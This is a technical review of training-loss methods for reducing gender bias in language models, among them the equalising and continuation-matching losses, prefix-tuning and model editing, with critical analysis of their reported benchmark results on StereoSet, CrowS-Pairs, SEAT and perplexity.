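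At λ = 1, the co-occurrence bias fell by 59%, from 0.531 to 0.218, while perplexity rose by 2.7%. Some rise in perplexity is expected because the held-out text has the same gender imbalance as the training text, and a model that doesn't reproduce the imbalance predicts such text slightly less well.

The figures for occupation given gender can't be averages, although the published formula defines them that way. An average log-probability gap of 97.8 would make an occupation about 10⁴² times as likely after one gendered word as after the other. The figures are probably sums over some of the words or templates. If so, the relative changes are still meaningful.

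### Why the probe fell long before the text changed

At λ = 0.01, the probe for gender given occupation fell from 1.447 to 0.111. After a phrase like "The doctor is a", one word of a typical pair was about 4.3 times as likely as the other in the baseline and 1.1 times as likely with the loss. But the co-occurrence bias of the generated text fell only from 0.531 to 0.492, or 7%, and the adjusted score fell by 13%. At λ = 0.1, the probe was down by 99% and the co-occurrence bias by 14%.

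The probe measures nearly the same thing as the loss. Both average the same gaps over the same 223 pairs, but the loss does this at every position in the news text, while the probe does it after a set of template phrases. A low probe score therefore shows that the training carried over to new sentences, but it is little evidence about other forms of bias.

The average over pairs also counts all 223 pairs equally, although "he" and "she" are far more common in running text than "congressman" and "congresswoman". It can therefore hide a large imbalance in the words that matter most. If "he" were three times as likely as "she" and the other 222 pairs were even, the probe would be about 0.005, lower than the score at λ = 0.1. The text generated at that setting still had 46% more male words than female ones, slightly more than the baseline's 42%.

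The size of the penalty also suggests that the loss equalises rare pairs first and pronouns last. Averaged over 223 pairs, the absolute loss can fully close the gap between two words' probabilities only if their frequencies in the training text differ by less than 2λ/223. At λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.00009, which is enough for most rare nouns but far too small for pronouns in a typical sentence about a person. At λ = 1, it is 0.009. These thresholds are only a rough guide for a real network. In the experiment, the ratio of male to female words began to fall only somewhere between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5.

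Much of the later improvement came from a fall in the ratio of male to female words. When a text has 1.415 male words for every female one, even a word with no association to either gender gets a co-occurrence score of log 1.415, or 0.35. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the ratio fell from 1.463 to 1.049 and the unadjusted score fell by 53%, but the score adjusted for the ratio fell by only 26%. The models came to write about women almost as often as men, but what they wrote about each changed less.

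The adjusted score may already have been close to the lowest value it could realistically reach. Because it averages absolute values, chance differences do not cancel out. Even if each appearance were equally likely to be near a male or a female word, a word that appears 20 times near gendered words would have an expected score of about 0.37, and one that appears 200 times would have about 0.11. Qian and colleagues left out words with 20 or fewer appearances. The adjusted scores for CDA, for the combined method and for every λ from 0.8 up lie between 0.145 and 0.157, which could be close to what chance alone would produce.

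In 2025, Shrestha and Srinivasan also reduced bias in model probabilities with a similar loss, a KL loss with a 50/50 target. It removed over 98% of the occupational bias in BERT-type models, measured as the distance of the predicted genders from an even split, which is what the loss penalises. The models' language-modelling loss on other text rose by 2.3% to 14.5%.

### Could the model still tell "he" from "she"?

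The bias measured by the probe for occupation given gender fell by 99% at λ = 1. This is odd because the loss acts only on the probabilities of gendered words, not on the probability of "doctor". The embedding bias also fell almost to zero, although the loss has no term for the embeddings.

One possible explanation is that the network merged the two words of each pair. The logit of a word is the product of its output vector and the network's internal state, plus a constant. For "he" and "she" to have equal logits in every state, their output vectors must be the same, at least in every direction the network uses. Many language models use the same vectors for input and output. In such a model, "He is a" and "She is a" would be the same input, so "doctor" would be equally likely after both, and every occupation would be equally far from "he" and "she". Qian and colleagues do not say whether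 their network shared its vectors in this way.

A model that had merged gendered words would have lost not only stereotypes but also the ability to predict "she" rather than "he" in a sentence about "my sister". The small rise in perplexity doesn't rule this out, because perplexity is averaged over all words. At λ = 1 the cross-entropy rose by 0.026 per word. If 4% of the words were gendered (an assumed figure), an increase of 0.65 on each of them would account for the whole rise, and going from certainty about a word's gender to even odds adds 0.69. However, the model that combined the loss with CDA had an embedding bias of zero and no rise in perplexity compared with CDA alone, which fits the merging explanation less well. The experiment did not test whether pronouns agreed with words like "sister", which would have shown whether merging had occurred.

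Qian and colleagues named two other limits. The method needs a fixed list of word pairs, as do CDA and the embedding penalty. Methods based on pairs also can't properly handle words such as "pregnant", which are tied to one gender but have no counterpart.

### The comparison with CDA and the embedding penalty

CDA did slightly better than the loss on generated text, with a co-occurrence bias of 0.208 against 0.218 for the loss at λ = 1. Its perplexity was also lower, at 118.0 against 121.0. The difference in bias is too small to rank the two methods, especially as only one figure is reported per setting, with no spread over repeated runs.

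The loss did far better than CDA on the probes. With CDA, the score for gender given occupation was still 0.703, meaning that one word of a typical pair was twice as likely as the other. Because the swapped corpus treats both genders identically, Qian and colleagues argued that the bias left in the model proves that the model itself needs constraints, and that "dataset debiasing alone cannot be trusted".

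That conclusion is too strong. The probe is almost the same as the loss's training objective, so it was bound to favour the loss. CDA would also be expected to leave a gap, because the model started from word vectors trained on other, unswapped text and saw few examples of the rare pairs, which count as much as "he" and "she" in the probe. The two methods scored about the same on the generated text, which neither trains on directly.

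The combination of CDA and the loss at λ = 0.5 had the lowest score on every measure of bias. Adding the loss to CDA mainly lowered the scores on the probes; on generated text, the score fell only from 0.208 to 0.205. CDA seems to have removed the loss's harm to perplexity, which was 118.0 with both and 120.3 with the loss alone. After "The nurse said that", the swapped corpus has "he" as often as "she", so cross-entropy no longer conflicts with the equalising loss.

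The embedding penalty did worst. It lowered the co-occurrence bias to 0.381, but only by balancing the numbers of male and female words. The adjusted score rose from 0.282 to 0.329 and the scores on both probes also rose, so other words became more strongly associated with gender. The penalty lowered embedding bias, its direct target, only to 0.373, while the output loss lowered it to 0.077 at its smallest weight.

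### The same loss in BERT

In *He is very intelligent, she is very beautiful?*, Garimella, Amarnath and colleagues (2021) applied the loss to BERT, a masked model with 110 million parameters already trained on a very large corpus, whereas earlier work had trained a small network from scratch. They continued BERT's training for about three passes over a much smaller corpus, adding the equalising loss over 65 gendered word pairs to the usual objective. This took about five hours on a single graphics processor. They did this separately with three corpora: a million sentences of news, a million sentences from Wikipedia (WikiText-103), and the 57,000 sentences of the Brown corpus, which covers 15 genres.

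They found that some stereotypes survived. Words such as "delicate", "pink", "nurse" and "receptionist" still formed a cluster in the model's vectors, and this cluster was closer to female words, as Gonen and Goldberg's work would predict. Another cluster, with "arrogant", "aspiring" and "bodyguard", was closer to male words. Garimella and colleagues therefore added a second training stage with a "declustering" loss:

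λ × |log( ΣP(aᵢ) / ΣP(bⱼ) )|

Here the aᵢ are the neutral words whose vectors lie furthest in the direction from "he" to "she", and the bⱼ are those furthest in the opposite direction. The loss is zero when the model gives the two groups the same total probability at the position it is filling in.

The declustering loss resembles the equalising loss but lacks its main safeguard, which is to compare only words that differ in gender and nothing else. "Nurse" and "bodyguard" are also different jobs, so a good model should favour the group that contains "nurse" in a sentence about a hospital. The declustering loss penalises it for doing so.

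Garimella and colleagues measured the effect with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which checks whether a model's vectors for concepts such as career and family lie closer to its vectors for men or for women. A score of zero means no association, and the original BERT averaged 0.355 over six gender tests.

| Corpus for further training | No added loss | Equalising loss | Equalising and declustering |
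|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.352 | 0.135 | 0.100 |
| Wikipedia | 0.473 | 0.173 | 0.422 |
| Brown | 0.373 | 0.255 | 0.172 |

The equalising loss lowered the score on all three corpora. Declustering lowered it further on two of them, but on Wikipedia it undid most of the gain and left the model more biased than the original BERT. Garimella and colleagues don't explain why. They ran the same experiments for race with six word pairs, and declustering helped on news but made things worse on the other two corpora. Across gender and race, it helped in three of six cases. The method also depends heavily on its list of word pairs, and one of the pairs for race was "slave" and "manager", whose meanings differ in far more than race.

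These scores probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Garimella and colleagues chose the values of λ based on results from a set of SEAT templates. They also point out that SEAT can detect bias but can't prove that a model has none.

### What human raters saw

In a more independent check, 131 crowdworkers in the United States reviewed completions from the original BERT and from the debiased model trained on news with both losses. They saw each model's ten most likely words for each of 50 templates, such as "The woman worked as a ___", and marked the ones they considered biased. They marked 28% of the original BERT's completions as biased against women, 2% as biased against men and 8% as biased against both. They marked 4% of the debiased model's completions as biased against either.

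Before debiasing, BERT's top five predictions for a woman's job at a company were "receptionist", "manager", "secretary", "treasurer" and "waitress". After debiasing, they were "manager", "partner", "secretary", "director" and "lawyer". For "She is very ___", words like "happy" and "strong" replaced "beautiful" and "pretty".

The ratings are better evidence than a probe, because the loss equalises gendered words, whereas the raters judged jobs and adjectives. But the raters often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.279, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Garimella and colleagues consider this decent for a subjective task, though researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they rely on such labels. The raters also did not see a control BERT with the same extra training on news but no added loss, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the equalising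 loss, declustering or the news text.

### Summaries needed a separate penalty

Filling in one word is a limited form of generation, so Garimella and colleagues also built a system that summarises news articles. They used the debiased BERT as the encoder, which processes the article, and trained a decoder from scratch to write the summary. They scored the summaries with a version of co-occurrence bias that covers only adjectives and adverbs.

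Debiasing the encoder alone barely changed the score, which went from 1.902 to 1.833 on the CNN/*Daily Mail* articles and from 2.131 to 2.123 on XSum, a second set of news articles. A summary takes its content from the article, so a biased article tends to produce a biased summary whatever the encoder has learned. Training also applied no penalty to the decoder, which chooses the words.

They then added one to the decoder:

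penalty = Σ e^(bᵢ) × P(wᵢ)

The sum runs over all adjectives and adverbs wᵢ, and bᵢ is the average absolute log ratio of the word's co-occurrence with female words to its co-occurrence with male words in the input articles. If a word appears four times as often near one gender as near the other, its weight is about 4. With this penalty, the score fell to 0.991 on CNN/*Daily Mail* and to 0.352 on XSum. The summaries overlapped with human-written ones almost as much as before. On CNN/*Daily Mail*, the ROUGE-1 score, which measures shared words, fell from 40.74 to 40.03.

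Unlike the equalising loss, this penalty doesn't compare the genders in the summary and has no target at which they are balanced. Even a perfectly neutral adjective has a weight of 1, so the decoder can always reduce the penalty by using fewer descriptive words. The bias score counts the same classes of words, so it favours this penalty, much as the occupation probe favoured Qian and colleagues' loss.

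Such a system may leave out information about how women are treated. One published example uses an article about two women who had escaped from an Islamic State brigade that punished people for breaking its rules. The unmodified system's summary had only one sentence about how the brigade treated women, which said that they received 40 lashes if they did not wear the prescribed dress. The fully debiased system's summary left this out, which Garimella and colleagues count as an improvement because the sentence might offend.

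## Does the loss work on whole sentences and larger models?

In 2024, Wang and Demberg extended the equalising loss to whole sentences and tested it on GPT-2 small, an autoregressive model with 124 million parameters. The StereoSet stereotype score, which is ideally 50, fell from 62.6 to 55.7 with almost no drop in the language-modelling score. The stereotype score also fell on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, although some of those runs damaged the model badly. The evidence on generated text is weaker, because adding random, untrained numbers to the model produced much of the improvement.

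### Where the penalty should apply

The 2019 loss covers every position in the text, even where an earlier word such as "girl" has already settled the gender.

An earlier, narrower version of the loss did not solve this problem. Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021), in *RedditBias*, used it to train DialoGPT small, a 117-million-parameter model of Reddit conversations. This version acts only where the next word in the text is on the list of pairs, so it skips words like "of". But in "My sister said that she was tired", it still acts on "she" and pushes "he" and "she" towards the same probability.

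They also weighted the equalising loss far more heavily than Qian and colleagues had in 2019. They tried weights of 10, 50 and 100 on that loss and 0.001 and 0.01 on the language-modelling loss, a ratio of at least 1,000, whereas the highest ratio in 2019 was 2. Perplexity on Reddit text rose drastically.

Barikeri and colleagues tested the loss on DialoGPT, alongside CDA and two penalties on the model's internal vectors. They measured bias by comparing the model's perplexity on stereotyped Reddit phrases with its perplexity on the same phrases with the group swapped. DialoGPT's gender bias was not statistically significant initially, and all four methods tended to push it in the opposite direction, for example by linking "nurse" with "father". The original model also had two significant religious biases. The equalising loss made only one of them insignificant, while CDA and one of the vector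 penalties did so for both.

The gender-debiased model did about as well as the original on two dialogue tasks, despite its higher perplexity. However, the researchers first trained each model further on each task, which could have repaired the damage. The extra training could also have brought back some bias, but they did not check for this.

Wang and Demberg's rule applies the loss only when a stereotyped word, and no gendered word, has appeared earlier in the sentence. In "The engineer told reporters that he would ask his wife", the loss covers the predictions of "told", "reporters", "that" and "he". The loss stops after "he", so the model can still learn that "his" is more likely than "her" later in the sentence.

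The rule depends on the quality of its word lists. The list of gender-neutral words includes "Einstein" and "Shakespeare", so the rule can treat "Einstein said that" as a context in which "he" and "she" should be equally likely. The gendered pairs include "governor" and "governess", so swapping the words in a news sentence about the governor of a central bank would change the person's job as well as their gender. Wang and Demberg did not train a version without the rule, so their experiment can't show how much it helps.

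### Four losses and a prefix

They collected news-commentary sentences that contain at least one gendered and one stereotyped word, then swapped the gendered words to make 13,995 counterfactual pairs. The four terms of the training objective have these weights:

- cross-entropy on both versions of each sentence: 1
- a continuation-matching loss: 50
- the word-level equalising loss: 200
- the sentence-level equalising loss: 250

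They chose the last three weights by trying values from 50 to 250 and keeping the combination with the best ICAT score on StereoSet's validation items.

The weights are much larger than those of 2019, but the model's logits are divided by 8 before the last three losses, to keep the calculation stable. In the word-level loss, this shrinks every gap between logits to an eighth of its size. A preference of 6 to 1 then has a KL loss of 0.006 instead of 0.357, which comes to about 1.25 after multiplying by the weight of 200. For small gaps, a weight of 200 has the same effect as a weight of about 3 on the undivided logits.

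Wang and Demberg used prefix-tuning, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged. In each layer of a transformer, a token takes in information from earlier tokens through attention. Every earlier token has a key, which determines how much attention it gets, and a value, which holds the information passed on. Prefix-tuning places imaginary tokens before the text, ten in this case, and gives them keys and values in every layer. Gradient descent adjusts only these keys and values. Every real token can attend to the prefix, so the prefix can influence every prediction. Deleting the prefix restores the original model.

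Training updated about 15 million parameters, or 12.4% of the number in GPT-2 small. Nearly all of them belong to a helper network that produces the keys and values during training and is not needed afterwards. The finished prefix contains 184,320 numbers (10 tokens × 12 layers × 2 vectors × 768 numbers per vector), or 0.15% of the model's size. Five passes over the data took about 25 minutes on one graphics processor.

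When Wang and Demberg instead trained all the model's weights on the same four losses, the stereotype score fell only to 61.6 and perplexity more than doubled. They suggest that full training overfits the small dataset. In *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) had also found that methods that train few parameters reduce bias at least as well as full training. In their tests, adapters (small layers added to the model) did better than prefixes.

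### Results on GPT-2 small

The table includes CDA and Controllable-Bias for comparison. Controllable-Bias searches for a text prompt that reduces negative regard for both genders. "Blank" and "follow-up" are StereoSet's two kinds of item.

| Model | Stereotype score, blank | Language-modelling score, blank | Stereotype score, follow-up | Language-modelling score, follow-up | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity | Regard difference |
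|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 small | 62.6 | 92.0 | 57.8 | 86.4 | 56.9 | 30.2 | 0.170 |
| Random prefix | 59.2 | 82.3 | 52.7 | 74.7 | 58.4 | 46.8 | 0.083 |
| CDA | 64.3 | 91.6 | 59.2 | 86.0 | 56.5 | 33.2 | 0.194 |
| Controllable-Bias | 57.3 | 79.2 | 52.0 | 80.8 | 51.9 | 33.0 | 0.060 |
| Four losses, all weights | 61.6 | 90.7 | 55.0 | 85.2 | 46.2 | 63.8 | – |
| Four losses, prefix | 55.7 | 91.4 | 54.4 | 84.6 | 51.5 | 46.8 | 0.052 |

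The fall from 62.6 to 55.7 on the fill-in items is the strongest result. It is statistically significant, unlike the falls on the follow-up items and on CrowS-Pairs. CrowS-Pairs has only 262 gender pairs, so a fall from 56.9 to 51.5 means the model favoured the stereotype in 135 pairs instead of 149.

The regard difference measures how far apart the proportions of negative, neutral and positive texts are for men and women. Each model generated 1,000 texts from openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", and a classifier labelled each text. The trained prefix cut the difference by 69%.

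### How much of the gain is damage?

The random prefix is a check on these results. It has the same form as the trained prefix, but its numbers are random, so it contains no information about gender. It still cut the regard difference from 0.170 to 0.083, about three-quarters of the trained prefix's reduction, and raised perplexity to 46.8, the same as the trained prefix. Most of the texts generated with it had neutral regard, which Wang and Demberg attribute to the model's inability to write fluent sentences with this prefix. A classifier finds little difference in regard between texts about men and women when both are equally garbled. However, only the trained prefix's reduction was statistically significant over five rounds of generation.

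StereoSet allows a better test because it also measures damage to language modelling. If a damaged model guessed at random on some of the items and answered the rest as before, its stereotype score and its language-modelling score would both move the same fraction of the way to 50. On the fill-in items, the random prefix moved the language-modelling score 23% of the way to 50, from 92.0 to 82.3. The same fraction would bring the stereotype score to 59.7, and the actual score was 59.2. Damage alone can therefore explain the random prefix's gain on these items.

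The coin-toss model is rough, but the trained prefix's gain on the fill-in items is far too large to be a side effect of damage. The prefix moved the language-modelling score only 1.5% of the way to 50, so the coin-toss model predicts a stereotype score of 62.5, but the actual score was 55.7. On the follow-up items, it predicts 57.4 for the trained prefix, and the actual score was 54.4. Its prediction for the random prefix on those items was also too high, at 55.3 against an actual 52.7.

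The rise in perplexity is harder to explain. Wang and Demberg attribute it partly to a difference in subject matter, since they trained on news and measured perplexity on Wikipedia. Training all the weights on the same news text raised perplexity even more, which fits that explanation. But the random prefix, which wasn't trained on news, raised perplexity just as much as the trained one. Perplexity on held-out news would have helped settle the question, but they don't report it.

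The trained prefix also changed what the model wrote about. About 60% of its texts had positive regard, far more than with any other method. The model continued "The man started working as" with "an ambassador to the United Nations" and made the woman a researcher for a non-profit organisation, whereas the original model had made her a prostitute. The regard classifier tends to rate politicians and researchers as positive, so a model that gives everyone an impressive job will have a small regard difference regardless of what it has learned about gender.

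### What each loss added

In a separate experiment, Wang and Demberg added the losses one at a time and chose new weights at each step.

| Losses used | Stereotype score, blank | Language-modelling score, blank | Stereotype score, follow-up | Language-modelling score, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.6 | 92.0 | 57.8 | 86.4 |
| Cross-entropy on swapped pairs | 61.0 | 92.5 | 54.7 | 81.8 |
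| + continuation-matching | 60.8 | 92.5 | 58.6 | 83.4 |
| + word-level equalising | 57.3 | 90.7 | 56.0 | 82.7 |
| + sentence-level equalising | 55.7 | 91.4 | 54.4 | 84.6 |

On the fill-in items, the word-level loss produced the largest drop, 3.5 points, and the sentence-level loss produced a further drop of 1.7 points. Wang and Demberg don't report how much these figures varied between runs, but similar runs on a larger model varied by about 1.4 points, so the contribution of the sentence-level loss is uncertain.

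On the follow-up items, where the model rates whole sentences, the sentence-level loss lowered the score by 1.7 points and the word-level loss lowered it by 2.5. These reductions mostly reversed a rise that followed the continuation-matching loss. Plain training on swapped pairs had already reached 54.7, compared with 54.4 for the full objective. The main benefit of the extra losses on these items was a higher language-modelling score, 84.6 instead of 81.8.

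Each loss's contribution also depends on the order in which they are added. Removing the continuation-matching loss from the full objective lowered the ICAT from 81.0 to 77.6 on the fill-in items and from 77.1 to 75.2 on the follow-up items, although this loss seems useless or harmful in the table.

### What people found in the text

Human raters read ten pairs of sentences from each model and gave each model overall scores from 1 to 5. The average fairness score rose from 2.83 to 4.50, the highest of all the methods. Clarity fell from 3.67 to 3.50, and factual plausibility from 3.50 to 3.33.

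Wang and Demberg do not give the number of raters, but every average is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that there were six. If so, the drop in clarity amounts to one rater giving one point less, while the rise in fairness is ten points in total, which is harder to dismiss. Agreement between raters was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.055. This statistic can understate agreement on rating scales, because it counts a 4 and a 5 as just as far apart as a 1 and a 5. Even so, ratings from so few people, who often disagreed, are weak evidence.

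The researchers' own reading of 100 generated sentences is more informative. They found almost no occupational stereotypes, and the model gave all types of job to both genders. They also found four kinds of problem:

- **Topic:** 24 sentences mentioned jobs in politics, academia or science, compared with 11 from the original model.
- **Mismatched gender:** 12 sentences had errors such as "The man was well-known for her role in the campaign", compared with 7 from the original.
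- **Incoherence:** 7 sentences (9 by another count in the same paper) were repetitive or made little sense, compared with 8 from the original.
- **Implicit stereotypes:** in 6 sentences, the bias lay in the story. Women were described through their husbands or as victims of assault, while men's wives rarely came up.

One of the mismatched sentences describes a man who worked as a teacher and later became an actress. The rule about gendered contexts is meant to prevent this kind of error. The word-level loss is turned off after "man", but the prefix influences predictions in every context, so what it learns from sentences about engineers can also affect sentences about men. With counts of 12 and 7, the increase could also be due to chance.

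A word-level loss can't easily correct the implicit stereotypes, because no single word in "The woman was known for her husband" is wrong. The sentence-level loss could in principle correct them by comparing that sentence with "The man was known for his wife", but it is applied only to pairs from news commentary that contain a word from the stereotype list.

Wang and Demberg also trained the models to work out whom a pronoun refers to, using a test called WinoBias. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", the model has to choose between the two jobs. With prefix-tuning, the debiased model had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 57.7, compared with 53.1 for the original, and the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences shrank from 2.6 points to −0.2. However, training all the weights of the original GPT-2 on this task left a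 gap of only −0.5 without any debiasing. The results therefore show that the loss did not harm this skill, but they provide little evidence of how well it removes bias.

### GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B

Wang and Demberg also trained larger models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 2019) and Llama-2-7B (7 billion parameters, 2023). They kept the settings from GPT-2 small and repeated the training several times with different random seeds.

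| Model and items | Stereotype score before | After | Language-modelling score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, blank | 68.7 | 56.5 ± 1.4 | 92.8 | 90.0 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, follow-up | 59.5 | 54.7 ± 1.7 | 92.5 | 85.4 ± 3.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, blank | 69.1 | 61.2 ± 0.9 | 91.7 | 91.3 ± 1.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, follow-up | 66.0 | 57.8 ± 2.8 | 94.7 | 79.2 ± 6.8 |

Both models started out more biased than GPT-2 small. The loss lowered all four stereotype scores significantly and did little damage to language modelling on the fill-in items. On the follow-up items, Llama's language-modelling score fell by more than 15 points on average, and the worst runs scored close to random guessing. By the coin-toss calculation, that fall alone would lower the stereotype score from 66.0 to about 60.4, two-thirds of the observed drop.

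Wang and Demberg think that longer training and better settings would make the results more stable. This is plausible because they trained Llama for only three passes over the data, but they did not test it. They also report only StereoSet scores for the larger models, which don't show whether the text these models write became fairer.

### Related losses on newer models

*BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies a sentence-pair loss to models as large as Llama3-8B (2024). The sentences in each pair differ in the description instead of the gender. The loss pushes the model to give "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and "Girls tend to be more determined than boys" the same probability. This has the same weakness as Garimella and colleagues' declustering loss, because "soft" and "determined" differ in much more than their association with gender. A second term, the retention loss,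 keeps the probability of a meaningless version ("more fish than boys") unchanged.

They trained small editor networks, rather than the model itself, to take the gradient of the loss and compute a change to the weights in a few layers. On Llama3-8B, the gender stereotype score fell from 72.3 to 49.2, and the language-modelling score fell by 13.4 points. On Mistral-7B, the stereotype score fell from 70.2 to 46.2, which is below the target of 50. Damage to the model can't explain that result, because choosing at random would bring the score to about 50, not below it.

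These scores probably overstate how well the method generalises. In the evaluation, the editors compute each change from a batch of test pairs, so they have already adjusted the model to the kind of item it is scored on, and apparently to the same sentences. Xu and colleagues also replaced the descriptions with synonyms, but the original models already scored between 45 and 53 on gender in that test, so there was little bias to remove. Editing moved Mistral's score from 48.2 to 58.2, further from 50.

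Their experiment without the retention loss shows that a stereotype score can be misleading by itself. GPT-2 medium reached a gender stereotype score of 52.6, close to ideal, but its language-modelling score fell from 93.4 to 41.0, which means it rated the meaningless sentence above the sensible ones more than half the time.

A second team got worse results with the same method. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, ran the published code and found overall stereotype scores of 45.9 for Mistral-7B and 45.2 for Llama3-8B, counting race, religion and profession as well as gender. They list language-modelling score drops of 13.6 points for Mistral and 26.1 for Llama. The ICAT scores in the same table are consistent with these drops only if the two figures are swapped, so the larger drop is probably Mistral's. That would be about three times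 the drop Xu and colleagues reported for Mistral on gender.

Xu and colleagues did not test generated text, but Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) did in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, using a loss on pronouns instead of sentences. They first trained Llama-2-7B with an existing method that equalises the probabilities of female and male pronouns and also discourages gendered words altogether. The share of generated sentences with a gendered word fell from 29% to zero. The average gap between the female and male probabilities, as a fraction of their total, fell from 0.67 to 0.36. A gap of 0.67 means one gender is about five times as likely as the other, and at 0.36 it is still about twice as likely.

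They then trained a 50-token prefix, which acts only on the model's input, to make the original model imitate the debiased one. With the prefix, Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama, wrote text with no gendered pronouns but little variety. Given one prompt about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting, it began both continuations with the same two sentences about a sociable person who enjoys travelling. With the larger Vicuna-13B, the prefix removed every gendered word from the test outputs, but the gap between the pronoun probabilities hardly changed, from 0.45 to 0.43.

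## What if the loss compares the text that follows "he" and "she"?

A continuation-matching loss acts on the model's predictions after a gendered word, rather than on the probability of the word itself, as an equalising loss does. The training program gives the model two prompts that differ only in gender, such as "He works as a" and "She works as a", and penalises the difference between the model's predictions of what comes next. This acts directly on the probability of an occupation given a gender, which an equalising loss can change only as a side effect. However, it doesn't address how often the model writes "he" or "she" after "The nurse said that".

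These losses have produced some of the best stereotype scores so far, including on Llama-2. But a model can also make the two sets of predictions agree by ignoring the gendered word, and several experiments suggest that this partly explains the agreement.

### The Jensen-Shannon loss by hand

The usual measure of the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p and q are the two next-token distributions and m is their average, then

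JSD = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

where KL(p ‖ m) is the sum over all words of p × log(p / m). Suppose a model knows only three occupations and gives them these invented probabilities:

| Prompt | doctor | nurse | teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He works as a" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| "She works as a" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average (m) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For "He", the divergence from the average is 0.6 log(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.3), or 0.133. For "She" it is 0.117, so the loss is 0.125. One gradient step of size 1 on the logits lowers "doctor" from 0.60 to 0.57 after "He", raises it from 0.20 to 0.22 after "She", and reduces the loss to 0.099.

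*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula to compare prompts with and without a stated identity. It gives three reasons for preferring this formula to a plain KL divergence: the formula is symmetric, can't exceed log 2 (about 0.69), and stays stable when the two distributions barely overlap.

The loss only measures how much the predictions after "he" and "she" differ. It is zero if both prompts give 40% doctors, 30% nurses and 30% teachers, but also if both give only nurses, or the same random words. Something else, normally cross-entropy, has to keep the predictions sensible.

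It also penalises differences that are correct. Suppose the model gives "his" a probability of 0.5 after "He hurt" and "her" a probability of 0.5 after "She hurt", and the rest of the two distributions match. The loss is then 0.347, nearly three times the loss for the stereotyped occupations above. How much this matters depends on where in the text the program applies the loss. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* found that, in the high-divergence prompts it inspected, 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the divergence at the first word of the answer. Most of those tokens began content words associated with the identity, and few were function words.

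### Letting the model supply the prompts

A continuation-matching loss needs prompts that bring out the bias. Guo, Yang and Abbasi (2022), in *Auto-Debias*, searched for them automatically in masked models. Each prompt consists of a gendered word, one to five other words, and a blank. The search starts with the 5,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia and keeps the 100 that make the predictions after "he" and "she" differ most. It then tries every possible second word after each of those, keeps the best 100 again, and repeats this up to five words. The resulting 500 prompts are ungrammatical ("she professional domestic real ___").

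Guo and colleagues then trained each model for one pass over its prompts to minimise the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They counted only the probabilities of words on a list of stereotypes, such as "manager" and "receptionist", so the loss does not directly penalise correct pronouns. BERT's average score on SEAT, the association test on a model's vectors, fell from 0.35 to 0.14, and its CrowS-Pairs score fell from 57.6 to 54.9. ALBERT's CrowS-Pairs score overshot the ideal of 50, falling from 56.9 to 47.9. Guo and colleagues warned that more prompts and more training could bring the SEAT score very close to zero but would harm the model's command of language.

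Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, drop the fixed list of gendered words as well. Their method, HEIMAT, works in four steps:

1. It describes a person without giving a gender, for example someone who has driven lorries for twenty years, and ends with "this person's gender is widely described as". The program records the model's five likeliest answers.
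2. It asks the model for related words, with prompts such as "The opposite word to male is".
3. It puts each of these words back into the description and blanks out the job or trait. For autoregressive models, it reorders the sentence so that the blank comes last.
4. It trains the model to make the same predictions for the blank whichever word the description contains.

The loss in the last step extends the formula above to n prompts by averaging the KL divergence of each prompt's distribution from the mean of all n distributions. The published training loss has no cross-entropy term, so only the small learning rate and the short training limit how much the rest of the model changes. On the researchers' hardware, debiasing took half an hour, compared with 20 hours for Auto-Debias.

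| Model | CrowS-Pairs before | After | StereoSet before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.0 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 52.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 56.9 | 52.5 | 65.6 | 54.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 60.3 | 54.1 | 70.6 | 55.5 |

Of these gender scores, Llama-2's on StereoSet fell the most, by 15 points. The best competing method in the comparison, which adjusts the probabilities as the model generates text, scored 60.0.

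The GPT-2 comparison on CrowS-Pairs looks unreliable because the "before" score may come from a smaller model than the "after" score. The scores listed for the original model and three competing methods are identical to those another team published for a GPT-2 whose StereoSet score matches that of GPT-2 small.

A more serious gap is that Lan and colleagues report StereoSet's stereotype score but neither its language-modelling score nor the models' perplexity, so it is hard to tell debiasing from damage to the model. They check ability with GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. Llama-2's average went from 52.3 to 52.0 without any training on the tasks. By the coin-toss calculation, damage alone would have to turn nearly three-quarters of Llama-2's StereoSet answers into guesses to explain the drop in its stereotype score. Damage on that scale would probably have lowered the GLUE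 average by more than 0.3 points, though smaller damage could have gone unnoticed.

Lan and colleagues did not score any generated text. Their only evidence of what the debiased Llama-2 writes is a single prompt about a Black man, which the model continues before and after training. Before training, the model writes that a white police officer kills the man. After training, it writes that he has a serious accident and is on life support. Lan and colleagues count this as an improvement because the harm no longer comes from another person, but the story is still about a Black man coming to harm. They give no such example for gender.

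HEIMAT's French results are mixed. Lan and colleagues rewrote the prompts to handle French agreement, which requires forms such as "conducteur ou conductrice" for a driver of unstated gender. On a French version of CrowS-Pairs, CamemBERT, a French masked model, improved its gender score from 57.0 to 52.3. The score of the smaller FrALBERT barely changed, from 47.7 to 48.0.

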